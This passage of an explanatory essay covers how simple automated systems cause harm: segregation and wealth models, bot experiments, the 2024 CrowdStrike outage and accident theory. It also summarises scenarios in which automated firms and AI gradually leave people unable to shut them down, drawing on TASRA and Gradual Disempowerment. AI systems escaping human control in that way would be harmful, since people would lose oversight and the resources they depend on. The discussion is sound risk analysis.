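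Later work suggests that the mechanism is robust. *Schelling segregation dynamics in densely-connected social network graphs* (2025) reviews studies that found segregation on networks as well as grids. It also describes a 1991 study in which Clark replaced Schelling's assumed preferences with ones from American surveys. These differed from Schelling's but still produced segregation. Adding a small preference for neighbours of the other colour reduces segregation but may not prevent it, since *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms* (2015) notes that segregation can remain likely even when individuals actively seek diversity. The same paper notes that hardly anyone had tested these predictions on real people.

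### The yard-sale model

Simple rules can also produce extreme inequality of wealth. In the yard-sale model, which the physicist Anirban Chakraborti introduced in 2002, a computer repeatedly picks two agents at random and has them bet on a fair coin. The stake is a fixed fraction of whatever the poorer one owns. As *Nonlinear redistribution of wealth from a stochastic approach* (2020) sets out the rule, with a fraction of 20% it is

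new wealth = old wealth ± 0.2 × wealth of the poorer agent

where the winner gets the plus sign and the loser the minus sign. The bet represents the chance that one side gets the better of a deal.

Suppose the poorer agent has €100 and the richer one €1,000. If the poorer agent wins €20 and then loses 20% of its €120, it has €96. If it loses first, it falls to €80 and then wins back only €16, which also makes €96. Either way,

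1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

and the missing €4 has gone to the richer agent. After 50 wins and 50 losses, in any order, an agent that has been the poorer party throughout has 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, of what it started with.

This can happen even though every bet is fair. After two bets, the poorer agent is equally likely to have followed any of four paths, which leave it with €144, €96, €96 or €64. The average is €100, but three of the four paths end below that. Over many bets, a few extremely lucky agents keep the average up while nearly all the others get poorer. The richer agent is much safer because a €20 stake is only 2% of its wealth.

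Bruce Boghosian, a mathematician at Tufts University, describes the result for 1,000 agents in Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?* (2019). After enough bets one agent owns practically everything, even if they all began with the same amount. This happens even in a version that slightly favours the poorer agent, who gains 20% on a win and loses only 17% on a loss, because 1.2 × 0.83 is still just below 1. (If a loss cost 16% instead, the product would be 1.008, and the poorer agent would tend to gain.)

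A small amount of redistribution prevents this. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2015) describes a flat tax on wealth whose proceeds are shared equally among all agents. If average wealth is €1,000 and each agent pays 1% of its wealth after each bet, each receives €10 back. An agent with €50,000 loses a net €490, while an agent with €10 gains €9.90.

The poorer party loses about 4% over one win and one loss, or roughly 2% per bet. For the agent with €10, that is only about 20 cents, which the payment easily outweighs. The 1% rule works because losses shrink as an agent gets poorer, whereas the payment does not. The two effects balance at roughly €330, where the agent typically loses about €6.70 per bet and receives €6.70 after tax. Luck will still push agents above and below that level, but none can sink towards zero for good.

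The required amount of redistribution depends on what else is in the model. Boghosian's group also biased the coin towards the richer agent, to represent advantages such as cheaper loans. If the strength of this bias, ζ, exceeds the rate of redistribution, χ, a tiny group ends up with a share of 1 − χ/ζ of all wealth. He gives values of 0.036 for χ and 0.050 for ζ in the United States in 2016, which would make that share 28%. (Those values come from a version that also allows for debt, so the figure is approximate.)

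Boghosian's model, which has three adjustable numbers, matches three decades of data on American wealth to within a sixth of a percent. This close match does not show that chance bets caused the distribution, and people also get rich or poor through wages, saving and inheritance. The economist Gabriel Zucman told The Pudding (2022) that the model seemed relevant as a simple statistical description. The result also depends on who trades with whom. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) cites a proof by Börgers and Greengard that, on many networks, no single agent ends up with everything. Wealth instead collects in several agents, no two of whom are directly connected.

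Schelling's agents represent people, and Boghosian's represent people, households or companies, so neither model is direct evidence about robots. But both models prove that a large imbalance can develop without anyone or anything aiming at it, and the same arithmetic would apply to machines that followed these rules. The models don't establish whether any real machines do follow them, and only measurements like those on factory robots can show how much real machines affect inequality.

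The agents also lack most of the protections that people have. A person who kept losing would stop betting, and neighbours who disliked how their street was changing could meet to discuss it. Boghosian would say that poor people can't simply stop buying and selling, and he would be partly right, but they can vote for a government that redistributes.

### Bots that helped people coordinate

Experiments with real people avoid some of these problems. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, placed simple bots (programs that act as players) among 4,000 people recruited online. The people played in 230 groups, each a network with 20 positions. Every player chose green, orange or purple and could change colour at any time. Each group had five minutes to arrange its colours so that no two connected players had the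 same one. Players could see only their direct neighbours' colours, and they earned more if the group finished sooner.

A group can get stuck when every player has picked the colour least common among their neighbours, but two neighbours still match. Neither can reduce the conflict by changing colour, so someone has to make a move that looks like a mistake.

In most groups, three bots took the place of three people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose the colour least common among its neighbours, but some bots picked one of the three colours at random 10% or 30% of the time. At 10%, each bot made a random choice about once every 15 seconds.

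Groups made up only of people solved the puzzle in 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Groups with three bots that moved at random 10% of the time, placed in the best-connected positions, solved it in 17 of 20 games, with a median time of 103.1 seconds. The same bots did not help significantly in other positions. Bots that never moved at random did not help significantly either. They reduced the number of clashes but made the remaining deadlocks last longer. Bots that moved at random 30% of the time broke deadlocks but created too many new clashes.

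The helpful bots also changed how people played with one another, including people not directly connected to a bot. The more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours, so even useful bots could annoy them.

Shirado and Christakis tested nine combinations of the bots' randomness and position, and only one made a clear difference (p = 0.015). That result is less convincing as one of nine than it would be from a single test. But they had theoretical reasons to expect a little randomness to help, and another 20 groups did about equally well when the people knew which players were bots.

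*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes a later experiment in which 1,024 people played a game where everyone gains if enough players contribute. Bots intervened in people's choice of partners. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but here it rose from 60.4% to 79.4%.

### Bots that never changed their vote

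A simple bot can also make a group's decisions worse. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) studied a voting game with 2,520 people. Each game had two parties of 12 players and lasted four minutes. To win, a party needed more than 60% of the final vote, or at least 15 of the 24 votes, so at least three had to come from the other party. Winners received a payoff of 2 and losers 0.5. If neither party reached the threshold, nobody received anything, so giving way was better than deadlock.

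Throughout the game, players saw a poll of how a few other players intended to vote, and could change their own intended vote. In the balanced version, the poll showed three players from each party. Stewart and colleagues then rearranged who appeared in whose poll, while keeping every player's audience the same size. A party gains if its members appear just often enough to win over undecided opponents and waste little influence on people who already agree. This is called information gerrymandering, by analogy with drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

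In other games the researchers used six bots that always voted for their own party, whatever the polls showed.

| Arrangement | Average vote share of the favoured party | Games that reached a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls, no bots | No party favoured | 55% |
| Polls arranged to favour one party, no bots | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots placed to favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties mostly see their own side, no bots | No party favoured | 15% |
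| Bots placed equally for both parties | No party favoured | 0% |

The bots produced a small but statistically clear bias. They gave the favoured party 53% of the vote instead of 50%, which is less than one extra vote out of 24. That party did not win significantly more games than its opponent (p = 0.2), and rearranging the polls without bots had a larger effect on the vote.

The increase in deadlock seems more serious. With balanced polls and no bots, 55% of the games reached a decision. With six bots on the network, fewer than a fifth did, and with bots on both sides, none did. A decision requires some players to give way, and the bots never did. Each figure comes from a few dozen games at most, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 55% and zero is hard to attribute to chance.

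The bots in both experiments were mindless, yet they helped people in the colour game and distorted the outcome in the voting game. Fixed behaviour alone does not explain the difference, because Shirado and Christakis also ran games in which three well-connected positions kept the same colour throughout, and these groups did about as well as those with the 10% bots. The researchers had taken the three colours from a correct solution worked out in advance. Whether a player that never changed was useful or harmful therefore depended on whether people had set it to suit the whole group or to support one side.

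The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so they can be much more confident that the bots caused these differences than anyone can be about the causes of a market crash. But the games lasted four or five minutes and had at most 24 players, who could not discuss the bots or remove them. In the voting game, the six bots made up a quarter of all players. The 53% figure can't be applied to an election, which takes months and involves millions of voters, who know one another and have many other sources of information.

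### Newer experiments, and bots outside the laboratory

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended these experiments in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, using language models, whose behaviour is learned, instead of scripted bots. Random pairs of players described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds and saw how similar their descriptions were. When agents made up an eighth of the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in a group of people. When agents made up a third, the descriptions were 23% less alike than in a group of people, because neither side fully adapted to the other. At three-quarters, agreement recovered, but the groups settled on the agents' way of describing the shape. They used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical", whereas people had favoured words like "rabbit" and "sit".

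In one variation, the researchers told the agents to stick more firmly to their own descriptions. Agreement fell by a further 9.6%, and the agents had more influence on the remaining agreement. This fits the voting experiment, where inflexible players also made agreement harder. However, only 127 people took part in the study, apparently with one group per condition, so one unusual group could have affected the results considerably.

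Scripted bots had much less effect on a real platform. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit*, set up one account that looked human and one that was openly a bot. The accounts gave users symbolic awards, with short messages that praised their logic, empathy or integrity, or said they had won a lottery. Across 2,442 cases, including a comparison group that received nothing, the awards did not make people more active. Those who won a bot's lottery wrote slightly less over the next 12 hours, but that could easily be chance, because the researchers made many comparisons and did not apply the statistical correction they had planned. Users may ignore a bot that congratulates them once, so the result may not apply to bots that keep posting for months.

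Some scripted bots already work alongside people for long periods, such as those that programmers use to check proposed code changes in open-source projects. *When Bots Join the Team* (2026) cites research by Wessel and colleagues, who found that these bots help changes get accepted faster but reduce discussion among the people involved. A project may welcome both effects if the discussion was mostly about minor errors, but newcomers may have been learning from it.

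## The CrowdStrike outage and how large such harm could become

A bot that refused to change its vote could hold up a game for 23 other players. On 19 July 2024, one faulty file from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors its customers' computers for signs of an attack.

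### One field too many

CrowdStrike regularly sends small files describing new kinds of attack to the sensor, the part of Falcon that runs on each computer, so that it can recognise them without a new version of the program. People write the patterns in these files, and the company keeps them separate from Falcon's machine-learning models, so the failure was a case of pre-programmed behaviour.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a feature the company added in February 2024 to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

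For months this made no difference, because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st place. Any value would do there, so the sensor never checked it. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns, one of which required a particular value in that place. The sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20 and read whatever came next in the computer's memory. This mistake usually closes only the program that makes it, but Falcon runs partly inside the kernel, the core of Windows, where such a mistake crashes the whole computer.

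Several checks could have caught the error. The sensor could have checked that a 21st value existed before trying to read it. CrowdStrike ran 12 automated tests on the feature, but all of them used a wildcard in the 21st place. The program that vetted new files was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. Microsoft's certification tests covered each version of the sensor with the files available at the time, but this file came later.

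CrowdStrike also sent the file to everyone at once. According to its preliminary review, the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. In that time, an average of about 109,000 computers a minute received it and crashed. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of those computers and waited to see the result, about 85,000 would have crashed.

CrowdStrike released the file in a hurry because a computer that is still waiting for a new pattern has no protection against that attack. But a delay of an hour or two would have done most customers little harm. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and lets customers decide when to install them. It has also corrected the number of values and added the missing checks.

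### Why each computer needed repair by hand

Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that already had it. Falcon loads early when Windows starts so it can catch malicious software that also starts early. A crashed computer would restart, load Falcon, read the bad file and crash again, usually before it could download a corrected one.

The fix, according to GeekWire, was to start the computer in safe mode, where Windows loads only the essentials, and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, somebody might also have to find and enter a long recovery key. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that some administrators could automate the work, but many had to go from one computer to the next.

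The software spread the fault in minutes, but people had to remove it manually. Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed as cybersecurity firm welcomes court*. If each took ten minutes, that would be about 6,700 hours of work, or 33 hours without a break for a team of 200.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July, compared with the week before, and about 99% by 29 July. These figures cover all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers working again was probably lower. ITPro, however, treats the first figure as the share of affected computers that were working again.

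### Flights, hospitals and money

Doan and Day (2024) report in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* that the crashed computers made up less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft explained that the effects were so wide because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. Home computers seldom run Falcon, but an airline may use it on the computers that check in passengers and calculate aircraft weight.

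Passengers who sued CrowdStrike alleged that the outage cancelled over 5,100 flights and delayed up to 46,000 on the first day, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*. Delta alone cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, while United cancelled about 1,500, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Both airlines received the same file on the same day, so the difference must have come from how each had set up its systems and how it responded.

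The best evidence on hospitals comes from *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers were already scanning hospital networks over the internet to detect ransomware attacks, so they had measurements from before, during and after the outage. Of the 2,232 American hospitals with available data, 759 (34%) had a detectable disruption on 19 July.

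The researchers identified 1,098 services that had stopped responding and classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans, reading patients' records and monitoring unborn babies. Many of the others were services such as donation pages, or ones that nobody could identify. Of the disruptions found by scanning hospital networks, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

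These scans show that a service was unreachable but not why, so some hospitals may have had an unrelated fault. Unrelated faults can't account for many of the failures, because one of the two scanning methods detected 128 on 19 July, compared with an average of six a day in the previous two weeks. A more serious limitation is that the study did not measure what happened to patients. Staff may have worked around a missing system without harming anyone, or they may have made mistakes that no scan would detect.

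Parametrix, a firm that insures against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft had direct losses of $5.4 billion, which is the figure usually cited for the financial damage. Delta says it lost about $500 million. CrowdStrike's shares fell 32% in 11 days, cutting its market value by $25 billion, according to Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). That drop reflected investors' expectations for CrowdStrike, so it should not be added to its customers' losses.

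### Who has had to pay

Passengers have so far recovered nothing from CrowdStrike. Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Texas, dismissed their lawsuit in June 2025 because he found that the US Airline Deregulation Act overrode their claims (Computer Weekly, *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*). The Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld his decision on 20 May 2026 without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026). The passengers asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*), and by September one of them was asking the Supreme Court to take it (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

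Bloomberg Tax's article mentions the argument that suppliers liable for disrupted flights would charge airlines more. They probably would, but they would also have more reason to pay for testing.

In January 2026 Pitman dismissed a separate suit by shareholders, who said that CrowdStrike had misled them about its testing, but he allowed them to file an amended complaint. A state judge in Georgia let most of Delta's suit proceed in May 2025, and in June 2026 Delta and CrowdStrike were still suing each other. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say that Delta turned down their offers of help.

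The US government also investigated how Delta treated its customers but closed the case without seeking penalties, according to The Straits Times' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike*, which puts the number of customers affected at 1.3 million. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that United is suing an insurer for a $5 million share of its losses, after the airline's other insurers paid their shares.

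### Why spare computers did not help

The outage was a textbook common-mode failure because all the crashed computers ran the same security software. Engineers usually protect a service by adding spares, but this works only if the spares fail at different times.

Suppose a hospital has three computers for looking up patients' records, and each breaks down on one day in 100. If the breakdowns are independent, all three fail together with probability

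0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one day in a million. Now suppose that on one day in 1,000 a bad update crashes every computer with the same security software. The chance of losing all three is then about 0.001, a thousand times greater. A fourth identical computer would hardly reduce it. If the hospital instead ran different security software on one of the original three, it would lose all of them on roughly one day in 90,000.

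Using two products also has drawbacks, because staff have to learn both and an attacker has two sets of weaknesses to look for. Many organisations choose one product for everything, which can be sensible for each of them even if it leaves thousands of them with the same weakness. Identical robotaxis in a fleet also share the same weaknesses.

CrowdStrike is one of several companies on which many others depend. Computer Weekly compares its outage to a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which manages web traffic. A small change made a configuration file larger than expected, and the file spread across Cloudflare's network and caused crashes. A month earlier, Amazon's cloud computing service had a 15-hour outage.

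### Are some accidents impossible to prevent?

The sociologist Charles Perrow would not have found the CrowdStrike outage very surprising. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two features:

- Complex interactions, where parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see.
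- Tight coupling, where one event follows another so quickly and automatically that there is little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading.

A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a problem in one department can wait. An assembly line is tightly coupled, but its faults are easy to understand. A nuclear plant has both complex interactions and tight coupling. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they result from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

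He also thought that no form of management could fully solve the problem. People on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise when interactions are complex, but tight coupling requires immediate, rehearsed responses under central control. It is hard to organise the same staff in both ways. Adding a safety device such as Falcon doesn't necessarily help, because the device is another part that can interact with the rest.

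The CrowdStrike outage fits the first half of this theory well. A wrong count, a missing check and an unsuitable test did no harm until a new pattern brought them together. The second half fits less well, because much of the coupling was optional. CrowdStrike did not have to send the file to every customer at once, and it no longer sends such files that way.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations give a more hopeful answer. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. On a carrier, the most junior sailor can stop a landing. Whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. Crews train constantly and report their own mistakes without fear of punishment.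 This looks a lot like the mixture of central and local control that Perrow considered difficult.

CrowdStrike's shareholders described nearly the opposite kind of organisation. Citing former employees, they alleged that it had no quality assurance team and put speed first. No court has confirmed this, and CrowdStrike's own account describes quite a lot of testing. But every fix it announced was available before the outage, so better practice could surely have prevented this accident.

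That does not show that good practice can prevent all of them. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, and a good record can be partly luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the optimists' theory to do better there, but he found a long list of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. The wrong alarm rang at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed aircraft believing that war had begun.

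### How it could become catastrophic

An outage that ends in days is far less severe than a catastrophe that societies can't recover from. There are three arguments for how machines could cause such a catastrophe without being conscious, and none of them is mainly about a faulty update.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe say that people usually ask whether somebody misused a technology or whether it malfunctioned, and they think both questions focus too much on the last step before the harm. They think a technology can also be dangerous because of how it changes everyone's situation, which they call structural risk. For example, nuclear powers feel fairly secure because an enemy can't find all their submarines. If software became good enough at finding them, each side would have more reason to strike first in a crisis, even if the software worked perfectly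 and nobody had yet misused it.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell tell a story about companies in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI. It goes roughly like this:

1. Firms buy software that helps managers make profitable decisions.
2. Firms that leave more decisions to the software work faster and beat their rivals, so others follow.
3. Highly automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing start to trade mainly with one another.
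4. Together they can make nearly everything they need, and they no longer depend on human workers or customers.
5. People realise that these firms are using up things humans need, such as farmland and drinking water, but by then daily life depends on the firms and nobody can shut them down.

The machines in the story don't hate anyone, and no single person decides on the outcome. Critch and Russell treat the 2010 flash crash as a small, reversible example of the same diffusion of responsibility. The comparison fits steps 1 and 2, where many firms automate and nobody oversees the result, but it doesn't support step 4, because trading programs have never been able to run a mine.

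*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from companies to whole societies. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people to function. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If taxes on wages provide half of a government's revenue, it has a strong interest in keeping citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If taxes on automated companies provide nearly all of it, that interest is much weaker. The paper points to states that live on oil money, which can often function while neglecting their citizens.

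They expect the effects to reinforce one another. Companies that need fewer people have more money to spend on influencing laws, and the resulting laws may make it easier to replace people. Resisting alone would be hard, since a firm or country that kept humans in charge might lose to one that did not.

A fixed program could carry out some of these steps, but the catastrophic ones need much more.

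| Argument | Steps that fixed programs could take | Steps that need learned or more capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | Preset military responses that leave leaders less time to think | Finding submarines in huge amounts of unclear data |
| Automated companies | Reordering stock, running machine tools, adjusting prices | Managing a firm, negotiating unfamiliar deals, keeping a whole economy supplied |
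| Gradual disempowerment | Replacing people in routine tasks, applying benefit rules | Replacing most workers and officials, producing much of a society's news and culture |

The first column is largely familiar from machines already in use, but everything that would make the harm permanent is in the second. None of it obviously requires consciousness, but "just following their programming" poorly describes a system that can run a company in conditions its designers never considered.

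### Reasons to expect less

One objection is that people have usually stopped these failures quickly. The flash crash was over in about half an hour, and most of the computers that CrowdStrike crashed were working again within days. (Robodebt and the loss of factory jobs lasted for years, but they also developed slowly enough for governments to respond.)

This record is encouraging, but recovery depends on what broke. The crashed computers were undamaged and worked normally once somebody deleted the file. If a software fault destroyed large electrical transformers, deleting the software would not repair them, and replacements can take more than a year to arrive.

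People also adapt when computers fail. Nurses can write on paper, and airlines can fill in boarding passes by hand. Tully and colleagues warn that hospitals are often badly prepared for this and that medical errors become more likely. How long the fallback has to last also matters. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* cites an average of more than 24 days for hospitals forced onto such procedures by a cyberattack, far longer than most hospital disruptions on 19 July. Fallbacks also depend on staff who remember how to use them, and a hospital that has had no paper records for 20 years may have few who ever worked with them.

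Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. The last stage is slow. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give regulators and companies time to learn from small failures. They also expect people to remain in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI.

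This argument is a good reply to the story about automated companies, which requires thousands of firms to hand over their most important decisions. Better AI models alone would not refute it, because it is about how fast organisations change. It is a weaker reply to common-mode failure, because slow adoption of a product does not slow its updates. CrowdStrike took more than a decade to build its customer base, and then its software failed nearly everywhere in 78 minutes.

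It does not fully rebut *Gradual Disempowerment* either, since the change that paper describes could take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy, and consider these more important than a sudden takeover by machines. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about whether institutions can correct such problems as they develop.

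### What would settle it

The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that one is unlikely. If an event has not happened in n years and its yearly risk has stayed the same, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on that risk at about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Thirty years of heavily networked computers without a catastrophe would therefore rule out a yearly risk above about 10%, but not one of 2%. If the machines are becoming more capable, this limit applies only to the past, because the risk may be rising.

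People who fear a catastrophe need evidence of the intermediate steps. They could look for firms, in ordinary industries as well as software, that do better as they leave fewer decisions to people, and for supply chains that keep running without human staff. Evidence for the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* could come from tracking the share of tax revenue that comes from wages and whether governments pay less attention to voters as that share falls. It would also help to know whether anyone who tried to reverse course could withstand the losses. A firm that went back to human managers and stayed in business would count against the argument.

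Besides listing short outages, people who expect societies to cope would have to show that recovery times are not getting longer as dependence grows, that regulators can still halt a system much of the public relies on, and that dangerous uses spread slowly. Some of this is easy to test. For example, a hospital can switch off its records system in a planned exercise, ideally starting with one ward, to find out whether staff can manage on paper for a week.

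## What the cases share and where they differ

Nobody can rerun Robodebt or the flash crash without the software to see how much the outcome depended on it, but comparing the cases gives some idea of which factors mattered.

| Case | Rule the machine followed | People or money affected | Duration | Fault, or working as intended? | Decisive human choices | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
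| US factory robots, 1993–2007 | Repeat a programmed task | About 400,000 jobs | Years | As intended | How firms and governments treated displaced workers | Nothing, though some people found other work |
| San Francisco robotaxis, December 2025 | If unsure at a dark traffic light, ask a person and wait | 829 cars, 1,593 long stops | One afternoon and evening | As intended, but overloaded | Keeping the check as the fleet grew, with too few staff | Staff cleared the backlog and retrieved some cars |
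| Wuhan robotaxis, March 2026 | Unconfirmed, perhaps "stop if the connection fails" | More than 100 cars | Hours, then months of disrupted service | Fault, according to police | Not yet public | Police and company staff reached the cars |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Sell at 9% of recent volume, whatever the price | Over 20,000 trades later cancelled | About half an hour | As intended | Setting no price limit | Probably an automatic five-second pause |
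| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Keep trading until a counter says stop (the counter no longer worked) | More than $460 million | 45 minutes | Fault | Unchecked installation, no shutdown procedure | Engineers, eventually |
| American rents | Recommend a daily rent, using rival landlords' data | $3.8 billion in 2023, by one estimate | Years | As intended | Pooling confidential data | Lawsuits and a settlement |
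| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Divide a year's pay by 26 | About 433,000 people, A$1.763 billion claimed | Over four years | As intended | Ignoring legal advice, making recipients disprove debts | A court case and new legal advice |
| Bots in a voting game | Always vote for your own party | 24 players a game | Four minutes | As intended | Where researchers placed the bots | The end of the game |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Read the 21st value in a list of 20 | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes to spread, days to repair | Fault | Inadequate tests, release to everyone at once | Staff deleted the file, often by hand |

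The faults ended fairly quickly, while the effects that lasted for years came from machines doing what their owners wanted. This is probably because a fault usually hurts the owner. Knight was losing its own money, so it had a strong reason to stop. Landlords earned more from higher rents, and the Australian government was announcing savings, so the people best placed to stop those systems had little reason to. But nine well-documented cases can't establish a general rule, and they leave out any faults that nobody has noticed.

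### The same machine with different people around it

If people determine how much damage a machine does, different arrangements should lead to different amounts of damage.

Germany and the United States installed the same kind of robot, but total employment fell only in the exposed American areas. Works councils and unions were one of several differences between the two countries, so we can't attribute the different employment results to them alone.

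The company whose selling program ran during the flash crash had earlier sold as many contracts far more slowly. The two sales used different software, so comparing them shows how much the choice of program mattered, but not what the same program would have done under better supervision.

Robodebt is a better test because the agency, the tax records and benefits law stayed the same when the department stopped investigating each mismatch. Some of the increase in errors would have happened anyway, though, because staff had already dealt with the most suspicious cases.

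The CrowdStrike outage provides another comparison, between Delta and United, which recovered at very different speeds from the same file.

In all these comparisons the arrangements made a big difference, but they never eliminated the harm. United still had to cancel flights, and young Germans still missed out on factory jobs.

### The same instructions with people in place of the machine

We can also imagine giving the machine's instructions to people and changing nothing else.

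The most obvious difference is speed. Knight would have needed nearly 15,000 clerks, each placing an order every ten seconds, to match its faulty software.

Uniformity is less obvious. Suppose 1,000 benefit offices each have a 1% chance of misreading a new rule. If the staff of each office interpret it separately, about 10 offices get it wrong, and the other 990 give people a way to notice. If one program interprets it for all of them, the average number of wrong offices is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that none is wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. In the second case no office is doing it differently, so nobody can spot the error by comparing results. (Uniformity can also help afterwards, because one correction may fix every office.)

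Automation also removes chances for staff to slow down a bad policy by refusing instructions that seem unfair, complaining to a manager, warning a journalist or working slowly. People often do what they are told, though. Staff who ran the first version of Robodebt by hand applied nearly the same rule as the automated version.

The test's results differ by case. With human drivers, most of the San Francisco stoppages would not have happened. Landlords could have raised rents without software by sharing confidential data over the phone, though probably less efficiently. The test is of little use for factory robots, because they affect jobs mainly by replacing human workers.

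### The same machine with consciousness

If Power Peg, the old code that ran out of control at Knight, had been conscious but had made the same trades, Knight would have lost the same amount. Some philosophers would object that one can't add experience to a machine without changing its behaviour, because experience partly causes what a mind does. We would then have to ask what a conscious Power Peg would have done differently.

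To prevent the harm, the software in either case would have needed to detect that something was wrong, care about it and be able to stop. Power Peg had no working counter, so it could not detect when it had completed an order. Robodebt's software had a person's income for the year but no record of when they had earned it. Feelings would not have supplied the missing information, and with a working counter or a set of payslips, the software could have got the right answer without them.

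Conscious officials kept Robodebt going for years, even though several of them knew about the legal problem and had the power to act. Consciousness makes sympathy possible, but it does not guarantee that people will act on it.

A conscious machine could be harmed, which would be a new moral problem. If welding hurt a factory robot, the car plant would be harming the robot as well as the workers who lost their jobs to it. Consciousness might also affect the behaviour of AI systems that have beliefs about their own nature, in the ways that Erik Hoel worries about. None of the machines in the table is known to have such beliefs.

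### Contributing to harm and being able to prevent it

These tests give considerable support to Virginia Dignum and others who say that design and governance determine how AI systems behave. But the machines, as well as people, caused the harm.

Suppose 100 flats lose their heating because a controller has a wrong setting and no caretaker is on duty to correct it. Either the right setting or a caretaker would have kept all 100 warm. If we attribute to each cause the harm that its absence would have prevented, the shares add up to 200%, so it makes no sense to ask whether the harm was 70% human. Robodebt is similar, because most of the wrongful debts depended both on software that could process 20,000 cases a week and on officials who ignored legal advice.

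It is more useful to ask who could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Robodebt's officials, Waymo and Knight had all received warnings. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage without foreseeing the missing value, by releasing the file in stages.

The 2010 seller is a less clear case. Its staff could have foreseen that a huge sale would push prices down, and they could easily have set a price limit. But they could hardly have known that fast traders would pass the contracts back and forth while other firms withdrew.

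Hardly any individual buyer of factory robots could have prevented the overall effect. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which many small contributions produce a large outcome and none of them seems to deserve much blame. Governments, which did not buy the robots, were better placed to reduce the harm.

Warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight, because investigators know which ones mattered and can search for them. To judge whether Knight's staff should have acted on the 97 emails about Power Peg, we would also need to know how many similar messages arrived on mornings when nothing went wrong. The difficulty of recognizing warnings is a weaker excuse for Robodebt, where the government's own lawyers explained exactly what was wrong.

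### Whether human oversight works

If people are to prevent such harm, they have to notice a machine's mistakes and correct them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that they usually can't. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found three approaches:

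- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can get round such a rule by having somebody approve whatever the software recommends.
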